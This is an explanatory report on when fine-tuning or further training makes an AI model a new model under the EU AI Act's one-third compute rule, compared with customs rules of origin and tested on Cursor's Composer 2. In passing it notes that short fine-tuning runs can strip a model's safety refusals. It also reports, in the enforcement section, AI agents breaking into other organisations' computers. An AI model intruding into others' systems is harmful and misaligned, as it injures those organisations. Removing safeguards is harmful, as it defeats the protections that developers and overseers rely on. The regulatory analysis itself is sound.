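# Deciding when a modified AI model becomes a new model for regulatory obligations

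## Why it matters who made a modified model

A modified AI model is one that someone other than its original developer has changed, usually by training it further. Most organisations that want their own model modify an existing one because they can't afford to train a large model from scratch. AI laws place duties on a model's maker, but a modified model has at least two possible makers, the developer of the *original model* and the *modifier* who changed it. In European Union law, the *provider* is the person or body that counts as the maker and owes the duties. Regulators therefore need to distinguish a changed copy of an old model from a new model with a new provider. Customs authorities have long made similar distinctions to decide which country a product comes from when several contributed to it, and they have plenty of experience of how such distinctions fail.

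The American software company Cursor put its coding model Composer 2 on sale on 19 March 2026. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its researchers compared several existing models and chose Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI had published for others to use. They trained it further on a large body of data, mostly code, and then on a large set of programming tasks, rewarding good solutions. The launch post gave prices and test scores but did not name Kimi, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports. An outside developer then spotted a reference to Kimi in Cursor's software, and Cursor confirmed that it had built on the model. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership.

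Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, put Kimi's share of Composer 2 at about a quarter, but reports differ on what that figure measures. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes it as a quarter of the pre-training, while Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* describes it as a quarter of all the computation that went into the final model. If it covers all the computation, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. For the successor, Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) gives Cursor's share as 85%, or between five and six times Moonshot's.

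Someone has to document a model like this, test it for dangers, and answer to the authorities if it does harm. Moonshot knows what went into the original and Cursor knows what it added, but only Cursor's name is on the product.

### Ways of modifying a model

A language model is a very long calculation, and its *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers in it that training adjusts. Anyone who has the file of weights can run, copy and change the model. An *open-weight* model is one whose developer has published that file.

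*Pre-training* is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and gains most of its general knowledge this way. Cursor's first step was *continued pre-training*, which is the same process on new, narrower data.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as model answers to customers' questions. *Low-rank adaptation* is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power, because the modifier leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to them. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, a person or a program grades them, and training makes the behaviour that earned high grades more likely.

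*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can reproduce much of the teacher's behaviour without containing any of its weights. *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models into one, for instance by averaging them, with little or no further training. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. It usually reduces accuracy a little and needs hardly any training.

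Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank methods of customisation, with prompts, settings and document search at the low end, fine-tuning above them and distillation at the top. Not all of these methods change the model itself. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, such as the interface that takes in a user's request. On that definition, a company that writes a prompt or connects the model to its own files has altered the system but not the model. Official definitions are often vaguer, which is one reason companies can be unsure whose duties they have taken on.

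### Counting the computation

Several legal tests turn on how much computation somebody used. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication. For large dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a standard approximation:

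C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from two passes through the network. For each token, the forward pass, which produces a prediction, uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4.

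One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model used more compute because its developer trained it on much more text.

Suppose a modifier fine-tunes all the weights of the 3.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. The formula gives about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 1/33,000 of the compute used to train the original. The parameter count cancels out, so this ratio is the number of new tokens divided by the number of original training tokens. Low-rank adaptation takes about a third less compute than full fine-tuning because the modifier doesn't compute adjustments for the frozen weights.

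The calculation is harder for Composer 2. Kimi K2.5 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters to process each token. Putting the total into the formula would overstate the compute about 32-fold, so the usual practice is to count only the active parameters. Reinforcement learning complicates the estimate further, because the model uses a lot of compute to write attempts, and rules differ on whether that compute counts. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%.

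### What a provider owes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to *general-purpose AI models* since 2 August 2025. These are models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission presumes that a model qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and generates language, images or video. Under the Act's European Commission's *Article 53* text, the provider of such a model must

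- keep technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, ready for the authorities;
- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. The July 2026 amendments to the Act, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes, left these duties unchanged.

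Providers of a *model with systemic risk* have heavier obligations. The Act presumes this status above 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The open-source exemption does not apply. The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations with fines since 2 August 2026.

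The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. According to the preamble, modifying or fine-tuning a model can produce a new one, but the Act does not define when this happens, a gap that Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also points out. The Commission's guidelines set a general standard, "significant change" in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a rule of thumb, that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines bind the Commission's own enforcement in practice but not the Court of Justice, which has final authority over what the Act means. The guidelines do not cover liability for damage, which is left to other laws.

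### Three answers and two errors

A developer that has published its model's weights cannot monitor or stop what others do with them, which is a reason not to leave every duty with the original provider. The Commission relies on a version of this argument for large modifications of models with systemic risk, where in its view the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how the risk will change. Leaving every duty with the original provider still has some appeal, since it knows the model best and is often the richer party.

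Alternatively, the modifier could take on all the obligations for the modified model. It chose the new data, can test the finished model and earns the revenue from it. But it seldom has the original training data, so it usually could not accurately summarize what the model was trained on. A five-person firm that changed a small part of a huge model would also have to document the whole model.

The remaining option is to split the duties between the original developer and the modifier, which the EU partly does. A modifier whose changes fall below the threshold has no duties as a model provider, though it may have duties for the AI system it builds around the model. If the changes pass the threshold, the modifier becomes a provider, but its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need cover only the modification. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modifier also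 takes on the safety duties that go with that status.

Hacker and Holweg want the sharing to go further. They treat every output of a customised model as the joint product of the original developer and the customiser. The developer would test the base model on standard benchmarks, and the customiser would test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps an untouched copy of the base model, investigators can rerun a harmful request on it to see whether the fault was already there. This seems sensible, but dividing the tests this way can miss dangers that arise from the combination of the base model and the customiser's changes. Suppose the base model is capable of something dangerous but refuses to do it, and the customiser's innocent-looking data happens to weaken the refusal. The developer can truthfully report that the base model refuses, and the customiser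 can truthfully report that the data looked harmless. Neither report will reveal the danger unless somebody tests the finished model for it.

Wherever regulators draw the line, they can make two kinds of mistake. They can cover trivial changes, so that a shop that trains a model on its returns policy needs a copyright policy and a public training summary. They can also miss dangerous changes, because a short, cheap fine-tuning run can be enough to stop a model refusing harmful requests, and a compute threshold high enough to exempt the shop will also exempt that run. Lowering the threshold to cover more dangerous changes would also cover more trivial ones.

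The Commission has knowingly chosen to err on the side of treating too few modifiers as providers. In its FAQ, it expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and in its guidelines it concedes that few modifications may currently qualify. How worrying this is depends on how closely compute tracks danger, and the Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities.

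### Rules of origin

Trade lawyers face a similar problem when a product is made in several countries. A shirt may be made of American cotton, spun into yarn in India and sewn in Vietnam, but the customs officer still has to record one country of origin. *Rules of origin* are the legal tests for choosing it.

The choice of origin can decide whether the importer pays a duty, how high it is, and whether the goods count against a quota. Origin also determines what the label must show, whether a government may buy the product, and whether anti-dumping duties apply (extra charges on goods that a named country's exporters sell abroad too cheaply). The Congressional Research Service's *International Trade* (2020) adds embargoes, such as American restrictions on goods from Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

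There are two kinds of rules of origin. *Non-preferential* rules apply to ordinary trade and give every import an origin, whether or not the importer likes it. *Preferential* rules decide which goods qualify for a reduced or zero tariff under a free trade agreement or a scheme for poorer countries, and an importer who claims that tariff must show that the goods meet the rules. Provider status is closer to the non-preferential kind, since it is mainly a burden and the law imposes it on providers without their applying for it.

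A product's origin is easy to determine if it comes entirely from one country. Otherwise, the general principle is *substantial transformation*, under which the product comes from the last country where processing turned it into something new. Governments apply this principle through three types of test.

The oldest test is an open standard, under which American officials consider whether the goods emerged with a new name, character or use. The International Trade Administration's *Determining Origin* gives two examples. Sugar, flour, dairy products and nuts from four countries become a product of a fifth when a factory there bakes them into cookies. Vegetables from several countries keep their separate origins if a factory only mixes and freezes them, and the label must list every country.

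A second family of rules replaces that judgement with a list. Customs tariffs sort all goods under numbered headings, and under a *tariff shift* rule a product gains a new origin if it falls under a different heading from its foreign materials. One such rule covers beer, wine, spirits and vinegar, but it does not count moves between headings within that group. Beer brewed from foreign malt therefore gains a new origin, but vinegar made from foreign wine does not. Other lists name the required process. Under the "yarn forward" rule for textiles, producers may import the fibre but must make the yarn and the fabric within the trading area.

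The third family measures *value content*, the share of a product's value that comes from a given country or region. The American agreement with Oman, for instance, requires at least 35 percent and also requires the article to be new or different.

No family of rules has become standard, and the trade lawyer Joseph LaNasa explains why in a paper excerpted in *International and Regional Trade Law* (Weiler, Cho and colleagues, 2016). An open standard can keep up with new technology and lets officials look past the form of a transaction, but businesses cannot predict the outcome. Precise rules are easier to plan around, but for the same reason they are easier to satisfy on paper while defeating their purpose. Members of the World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, set out to agree on one set of non-preferential rules by July 1998. They missed the deadline and suspended the work in 2007.

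A country may use different origin rules for different purposes, and Composer 2 has already run into something similar. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted a clause in Kimi's licence that requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the Kimi name prominently. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. So Cursor could well count as the provider under the AI Act and still owe Moonshot a credit, while members of Congress continue to treat the model as partly Chinese.

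### Where the analogy is weak

To justify where it draws the line, the European Commission cites the EU's general guidance on physical products, under which an important overhaul can make a used product a new one. Rules of origin are a looser analogy, and some of the differences are large.

A provider has to write documentation and run safety tests, whereas a country named as a product's origin under customs law has no such duties. Regulators deciding who counts as the provider therefore have to consider who has the data and skill to do this work. Customs law also assigns a single origin, based on the *last* substantial transformation, but two companies can both owe duties for parts of the same AI model.

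The stakes also differ, because origin, embargoes aside, mostly affects revenue and the protection of domestic industry. If officials get a product's origin wrong, the treasury loses some money or a local producer loses some sales, and customs can often collect the missing duty later. A mistake about who made a dangerous model may mean that nobody tested it before release, which a later payment can't fix.

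A modified model is also easier to copy than a manufactured good. A factory that wants to sell a million transformed shirts has to transform each one, and customs can inspect every shipment. A modifier does the work only once. After that, the weights cost almost nothing to copy and cross borders without inspection, and thousands of other people can download them and modify them further. If a regulator decides a year later that the first modifier was a provider, it can fine that company but can't recall the copies.

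## The European Union's one-third compute rule

The one-third rule is in section 3.2 of the guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission formally adopted them that November with different paragraph numbers, so it is safer to cite them by section number.

### From recital 97 to a third

Section 3.2 starts from recital 97 in the AI Act's preamble, which states that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". The Act doesn't specify when that happens, so the European Commission had to supply a test. It first rejected the strictest reading, under which every modification would create a new provider. In support, it cited the Blue Guide, the EU's guidance on physical products, where the criterion is a change to a product "aiming to modify its original performance, purpose or type".

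Under the Commission's standard, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes at least one of the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The change need not be an improvement, so a modifier who narrowed a general model to a single trade might meet the standard by making it worse at everything else.

A training log doesn't show whether a change is significant, so the Commission added a numerical threshold. Under this "indicative criterion", the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Significant change remains the standard, and the Commission promises to assess each case individually. A modifier slightly above the threshold could therefore argue that its training barely changed the model, and the Commission could argue that a modification was significant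 even if it used far less compute.

It is unclear how much room there is for either argument. Section 2.1 of the guidelines, on the separate question of whether a model is general-purpose, allows exceptions in both directions and gives examples, but section 3.2 gives none. The European Commission is also more categorical in its FAQ, where it treats modifiers as providers "specifically when" they pass one third. A firm that had used a day's training to remove a powerful model's refusals would quote that line in its defence, and the Commission would find it awkward to fine the firm for relying on it.

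The European Commission expects a modification that meets the one-third threshold to change the model significantly, but it does not derive the fraction from any experiment. It uses this expectation to justify each group of duties. The modifier should document the change because it may matter to authorities and to companies that build on the model. The modifier will probably have used a lot of data, so it should also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data. For models with systemic risk, the Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot foresee the effect of a large modification.

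If the original provider is excused only from foreseeing large modifications, it should presumably foresee smaller ones and account for them in its own risk assessment. A company that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk would then have to plan for other people fine-tuning away the model's refusals.

### What the rule asks in tokens

If a dense model's size stays the same, the parameter count cancels out of the 6 × P × D formula, so a modification exceeds the one-third threshold when the modifier trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

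Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12, or 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold for a general-purpose model and well below the one for systemic risk. If a company then fine-tunes all the model's weights on 1 billion tokens, it uses 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 0.007% of the original training compute. To reach the one-third threshold, the company would need to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens, 5,000 times as many.

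The difference in chip time is just as large. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in practice. At that rate, the fine-tuning run would take one chip about a day. Reaching the one-third threshold would take about 118,000 chip-hours, or five days on a thousand chips.

Low-rank adaptation uses less compute per token, so a modifier needs more tokens to reach the one-third threshold. The modifier would have to train on half as many tokens as the original developer, or 7.5 trillion in this example. A modifier who first cut the model to half its size would need two-thirds as many tokens as the original developer, because each token would take half as much compute as in the original training.

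These quantities weaken the Commission's argument about data. Five trillion tokens is enough to justify a copyright policy, but a billion tokens is still the equivalent of 10,000 novels, at about 100,000 tokens per novel. A firm could fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model on all of them without having to publish a summary of the training data under the AI Act, although copyright law would still apply to the copying.

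### Why the line moves with the original

The draft that the European Commission consulted on in April and May 2025 proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models. Anyone who used a third of that, about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, to modify a model would have become the provider, regardless of the original model's size. In the final text, the Commission raised the general-purpose threshold to 10^23 FLOP, explaining that several of its earlier reference models were non-commercial research projects and unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. It also made the threshold for modifiers relative to the original model's training compute.

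Under the fixed threshold, someone modifying the 7-billion-parameter model would have become a provider after training it on about 79 billion tokens, while 7.9 billion would have been enough for a model with 70 billion parameters. The Commission bases its case for a relative threshold on this difference. The same modification takes more compute on a model with more parameters, so a fixed threshold makes it easier to become a provider by modifying a large model than a small one. A relative threshold removes that inequality. The Commission adds that it should not discourage work on small models, since their threshold is lower but training them also takes less compute.

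This is a good argument for dividing by the number of parameters, but the rule divides by the original model's whole training compute, which also depends on how much text the developer used. The Commission gives no separate reason for including the amount of text. One of its reference models has 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, and another has 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. A modifier who trains each of them on the same 5 trillion tokens uses 42% of the first model's original compute and 14% of the second's, and so becomes the provider of only the first.

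A threshold set at a fixed number of tokens would have treated large and small models equally without this side effect. A model that has already seen more text may need more new text to change its general knowledge, but this is doubtful for safety behaviour, which a short training run can undo.

The one-third threshold also rises as developers train their models on more data. The Commission calls its criterion "primarily forward-looking" because it expects modifiers to use more compute in future. To reach the threshold, modifiers will have to increase their compute faster than the original developers do.

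### When the modifier does not know the original's compute

Many developers keep their training compute secret. The European Commission therefore provides substitute thresholds for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it either. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. These substitutes should rarely matter for open-weight models, because modifiers can often estimate the compute from the model's size, which is visible in the file, and the number of training tokens, which developers often publish.

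Where they do apply, the results can be strange.

| Original model's training compute (FLOP) | One-third line | Line if the compute is unknown | Effect of not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^23 (the example above) | 2.1 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | about 6 times lower |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 90 times lower |
| 5 × 10^26, systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 50 times lower |
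| 2 × 10^24, designated as having systemic risk | 6.7 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 times higher |

Suppose two firms each use 10^24 FLOP to modify the model in the second row. One knows the original model's compute, calculates that it used 11% of that amount, and has no duties as a provider. The other doesn't know the original's compute, so it becomes a provider for the same modification.

The low figures are defensible. A model above a threshold must have used at least that much compute, so a third of the threshold cannot exceed a third of the model's actual compute. A modifier who exceeds the actual limit therefore cannot avoid the obligations by not knowing the original's compute. This reasoning fails for a model like the one in the last row, which the Commission has designated although it used less than 10^25 FLOP. A modifier could use more than a third of that model's compute and still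 be under the substitute limit.

The original developer could remove this uncertainty for modifiers by disclosing how much compute it used to train the model, but it is unclear whether it has to. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the technical file that a provider keeps for the authorities must cover computational resources, but the FAQ does not list them among the information for companies that build on the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may therefore have the figure that a modifier lacks. The simplest fix would be for the office to tell modifiers on request whether a planned training run would exceed the one-third threshold, which it could do without revealing the figure.

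### How accurate the estimate must be

Even a modifier with good information must estimate compute. The European Commission allows an error of up to 30% of the reported figure and requires the provider to document its assumptions. But the one-third rule compares two estimates, and their errors can compound.

Suppose a modifier reports a ratio of one third. If the modifier's compute was 30% lower than estimated and the original model's was 30% higher, the true ratio is 0.7 / 1.3 × 1/3, or 0.18. If the errors are reversed, it is 1.3 / 0.7 × 1/3, or 0.62. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a modifier who reports 5 trillion tokens' worth of compute may have used from 2.7 to 9.3 trillion.

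The full range will seldom occur. A modifier that applies the same formula to both training runs will make similar errors in both, and these largely cancel. The risk of error is greater when the modifier estimates its own compute from chip records and the original model's from a token count in a press release. Ordinary fine-tuning falls too far below the threshold for these errors to matter, but they could decide a close case. Firms with a large budget and a reason to avoid the duties are the most likely to end up near the threshold.

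### Two meanings of training compute

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for determining whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute, which in principle includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

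The cumulative count includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. Discarded data counts too. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation used to generate all 100. The count excludes safety tests and other evaluations, research that only added to the staff's knowledge, failed data experiments, and the training of auxiliary models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. Special rules apply to distilled and merged models. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

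The difference between the definitions can be large. Suppose the model being modified generates the 100 samples itself, all of equal length. At 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, generating 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on 10 of them takes 60. A modifier of an ordinary model counts 60 units, while a modifier of a model with systemic risk counts 260. If 60 units were 10% of the original's compute, 260 would be 43%, so the same work would be below the one-third threshold under one definition and above it under the other. The gap narrows if the original developer also generated much of its own data, because that adds to the original's compute.

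It is not obvious what the narrower definition covers in reinforcement learning, where the model writes many attempts at a task and their grades determine how training changes the weights. Writing the attempts could count as contributing directly to the update, since there would be no update without them, or only the later training pass could count. The Commission's list of what to count does not resolve this. The gap matters because modifiers with large budgets increasingly spend them on this kind of training.

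The cumulative count, which includes the compute used to produce any existing weights that training starts from, also leaves a gap near 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a firm uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model that took 9 × 10^24 to train. The modified model has a cumulative count of 1.1 × 10^25, so the Act presumes that it has the capabilities associated with systemic risk. But the modification used only 22% of the original's compute, so the firm is not the provider under the one-third rule. The original developer's model never reached 10^25, so under the numerical thresholds alone, nobody owes the safety duties for the modified model. The Commission could close the gap by treating a modification that crosses 10^25 as a significant change in systemic risk, as the general standard would allow. Some American bills and laws also count compute from the start of training, but they use fixed thresholds.

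### The original provider and its customers

The one-third rule never applies to the original provider. Under section 2.2 of the guidelines, the European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Any later changes made by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, are part of the same model. Even if the provider used ten times the original compute on further training, it would still have the same model in law. The Commission's reason is that developers work in overlapping steps, which makes it hard to say where one version ends and the next begins.

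A provider that retrains its own model already has duties for that model throughout its lifecycle. It must keep the documentation up to date, apply its copyright policy to new data and, if the model poses systemic risk, continue to assess that risk. Calling the retrained version a new model would mostly create a second set of paperwork for the same company.

The compliance deadline can depend on who modifies the model. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that date to the model's whole lifecycle. A company that keeps training its own older model can therefore release improved versions in 2026 and still rely on the later date. If another company does the same amount of training on that model and uses more than one third of the original training compute, it becomes the provider of a new model and has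 to comply immediately.

Much therefore depends on who modifies the model. Many companies fine-tune through an API, an interface for uploading training examples to the developer. The developer then trains a private copy of the model on its own servers. The customer chooses the data but never receives the weights. In a footnote, the European Commission leaves such cases to individual assessment and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

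If control determines who the modifier is, the developer is modifying its own model, and the lifecycle rule keeps the result within its existing duties however much compute the customer pays for. A customer who downloads the weights and does the same training independently is a modifier, and may become a provider. This has some logic, because whoever holds the weights can test the finished model and withdraw it. It also makes the developer responsible for data that customers selected, which gives it a reason to screen their uploads.

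### Duties on the far side of the line

A modifier who becomes a provider must prepare documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary covering only the modification. The Act's preamble describes the modifier as adding to existing technical documentation. But under the open-source exemption, the original developer may not have to write any, so some modifiers will have nothing to add to.

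The modifier's obligations are much heavier if the original was a model with systemic risk. In that case, the European Commission presumes that the modified model has the same high level of capability and places it in the same class. The modifier must notify the Commission, sometimes before training has finished, giving the estimated compute to two significant figures and explaining the estimation method. A modifier can be fined solely for failing to give this notice when required.

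The modifier must then meet all the safety duties. Unlike the paperwork, these cannot sensibly be limited to the modification, because the danger may come from new training acting on old abilities. The modifier can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot avoid the duties by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there was none.

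A firm that modifies such a model with 32% of the original compute has no duties as a model provider, but at 34% it has to run a safety programme. The firm can also deliberately stay below the one-third threshold by limiting the compute it uses or splitting the work into several smaller runs.

### Composer 2

Cursor's coding model, built on Kimi K2.5, is a rare public case of a modification that exceeded the one-third threshold. In a post of 20 March 2026, reproduced by Dataconomy, Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson wrote that about a quarter of "the compute spent on the final model" came from the base and "the rest is from our training". His statement is clearer than the press reports based on it, which disagreed about whether Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of all the computation or only of the pre-training.

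The ratio of Cursor's compute to the original model's is therefore about 3, nine times the one-third threshold. A modifier exceeds that threshold once it has contributed more than a quarter of the total compute, and Cursor contributed about three-quarters. Cursor's *Composer* product page confirms the 85% share reported for the successor, which gives a ratio of 5.7. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, both models started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint.

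These are a company's rounded figures, and Cursor had just been criticised for not mentioning Kimi, so it had reason to stress its own contribution. Robinson also did not explain what he had counted. Even so, the worst combination of 30% errors would lower the ratio only from 3 to 1.6, still well above a third. If Robinson's figure includes the computation used to write attempts during reinforcement learning, and the narrower definition excludes it, that computation would have to be eight-ninths of Cursor's total to bring the ratio down to a third.

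The cumulative definition would exclude some of Cursor's compute in any case, because it was used for research that contributed to Composer 2 only through what the staff learned. Before training Composer 2, Cursor tested its method on a smaller Qwen model, at three levels of compute, to learn whether better pre-training would lead to better results later.

Control of the weights also points to Cursor. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Moonshot said that Cursor had access to Kimi through a platform hosted by another company, Fireworks AI. According to Cursor, Fireworks ran the copies of the model that attempted programming tasks, while Cursor calculated the weight changes on its own training cluster and sent them to Fireworks after each step. Moonshot controlled neither the cluster nor the copies that Fireworks ran, and a commercial partnership does not by itself mean that Cursor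 was acting on Moonshot's behalf.

Composer 2 probably meets the Commission's standard for a significant change from Kimi K2.5, since a large change in capability is enough. On Cursor's own test of programming tasks, Cursor measured a rise from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On a third test, of fixing bugs in several programming languages, it rose from 65.1 to 73.7, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi using its own set-up. Using three times the original's compute therefore produced a large improvement on the tasks Cursor cared about, but possibly almost none on a related one. The scores also suggest that compute is only a rough guide to how much a model changes when the new training is narrow.

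Composer 2 is probably not too specialised to count as a general-purpose model, though Cursor could argue otherwise. The European Commission excludes models that can only transcribe speech or play chess, even if they used a great deal of compute. But it counts code as text, and a programming assistant that writes plans, answers questions and searches the web does far more than those models. Cursor offers Composer 2 only inside its own products, but the Commission still considers a model to be on the market when its provider builds it into its own application and sells that application in the EU.

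If Composer 2 is a general-purpose model on the EU market, Cursor very likely owes the duties of a provider for the three-quarters of the compute it contributed. It may owe more if the model's cumulative compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That total includes Kimi K2.5's compute, so Composer 2 is over the threshold if Kimi K2.5 took more than a quarter of that amount, or 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Since Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, it would have reached that level with about 13 trillion training tokens. For Composer 2.5, in which Kimi's share is only 15%, fewer than 8 trillion would be enough. The Commission's reference models are far smaller, and most were trained on between 10 and 36 trillion tokens. Composer 2 could easily be above the threshold and Composer 2.5 probably is, even if Kimi K2.5 itself is below it.

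Cursor would then have to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties, or show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. That would be harder to show because Cursor's technical report advertises accuracy "competitive with the strongest frontier models".

It is less clear whether Composer 2.5 is a new modification of Kimi or a continuation of Composer 2. If it is a new modification, Cursor needs a second set of documents; otherwise, Cursor only has to update the first. A provider's later versions normally belong to the same model, whose lifecycle began with the large pre-training run, but here Moonshot did that run. The guidelines do not explain when a modifier's own lifecycle starts.

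### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's powers have included evaluating AI models, restricting access to them, and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A small modifier could therefore, in theory, face a fine larger than its revenue.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of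 the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had not published a training summary.

The Commission's tone then hardened after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about two such incidents. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers the incidents.

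Those two cases concern companies' own models, so the one-third rule does not apply to them. It could matter for the copyright requests, but Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and it is not known whether the office treated any recipient as a provider because it had modified a model. It is also not known whether the office has applied the rule to anyone else or begun to revise it. The European Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines in light of experience, and has said it may eventually use benchmarks alongside compute to decide which models are general-purpose.

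To apply the rule, the office will first have to find the firms that modify models. A firm that calculates a ratio below one third has no duties as a provider, so it doesn't have to notify the office or show its calculation. A firm that calculates wrongly, or not at all, looks the same from outside. Mätzler notes that the office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on models, any of which could alert it to such firms. In Cursor's case, the facts came out only through an outside developer's discovery and an executive's post.

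## Fixed and cumulative compute thresholds in American bills and laws

The EU's one-third rule measures a modification as a fraction of the original model's training compute. Lawmakers could instead set a fixed threshold for added compute, regardless of the original model's size, and hold anyone who exceeds it responsible for the modified model. They could also set a cumulative threshold, which applies once the original and all later training together exceed a certain total.

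California has tried fractional, fixed and cumulative thresholds. In June 2024 legislators replaced the fractional threshold in SB 1047 with a fixed one, but the governor later vetoed the bill. SB 53, the narrower law that followed in 2025, uses a cumulative total, and New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definition. All these texts cover only very large models, with a main threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. They count both integer and floating-point operations.

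### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version would have applied to "covered" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, test whether the model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable.

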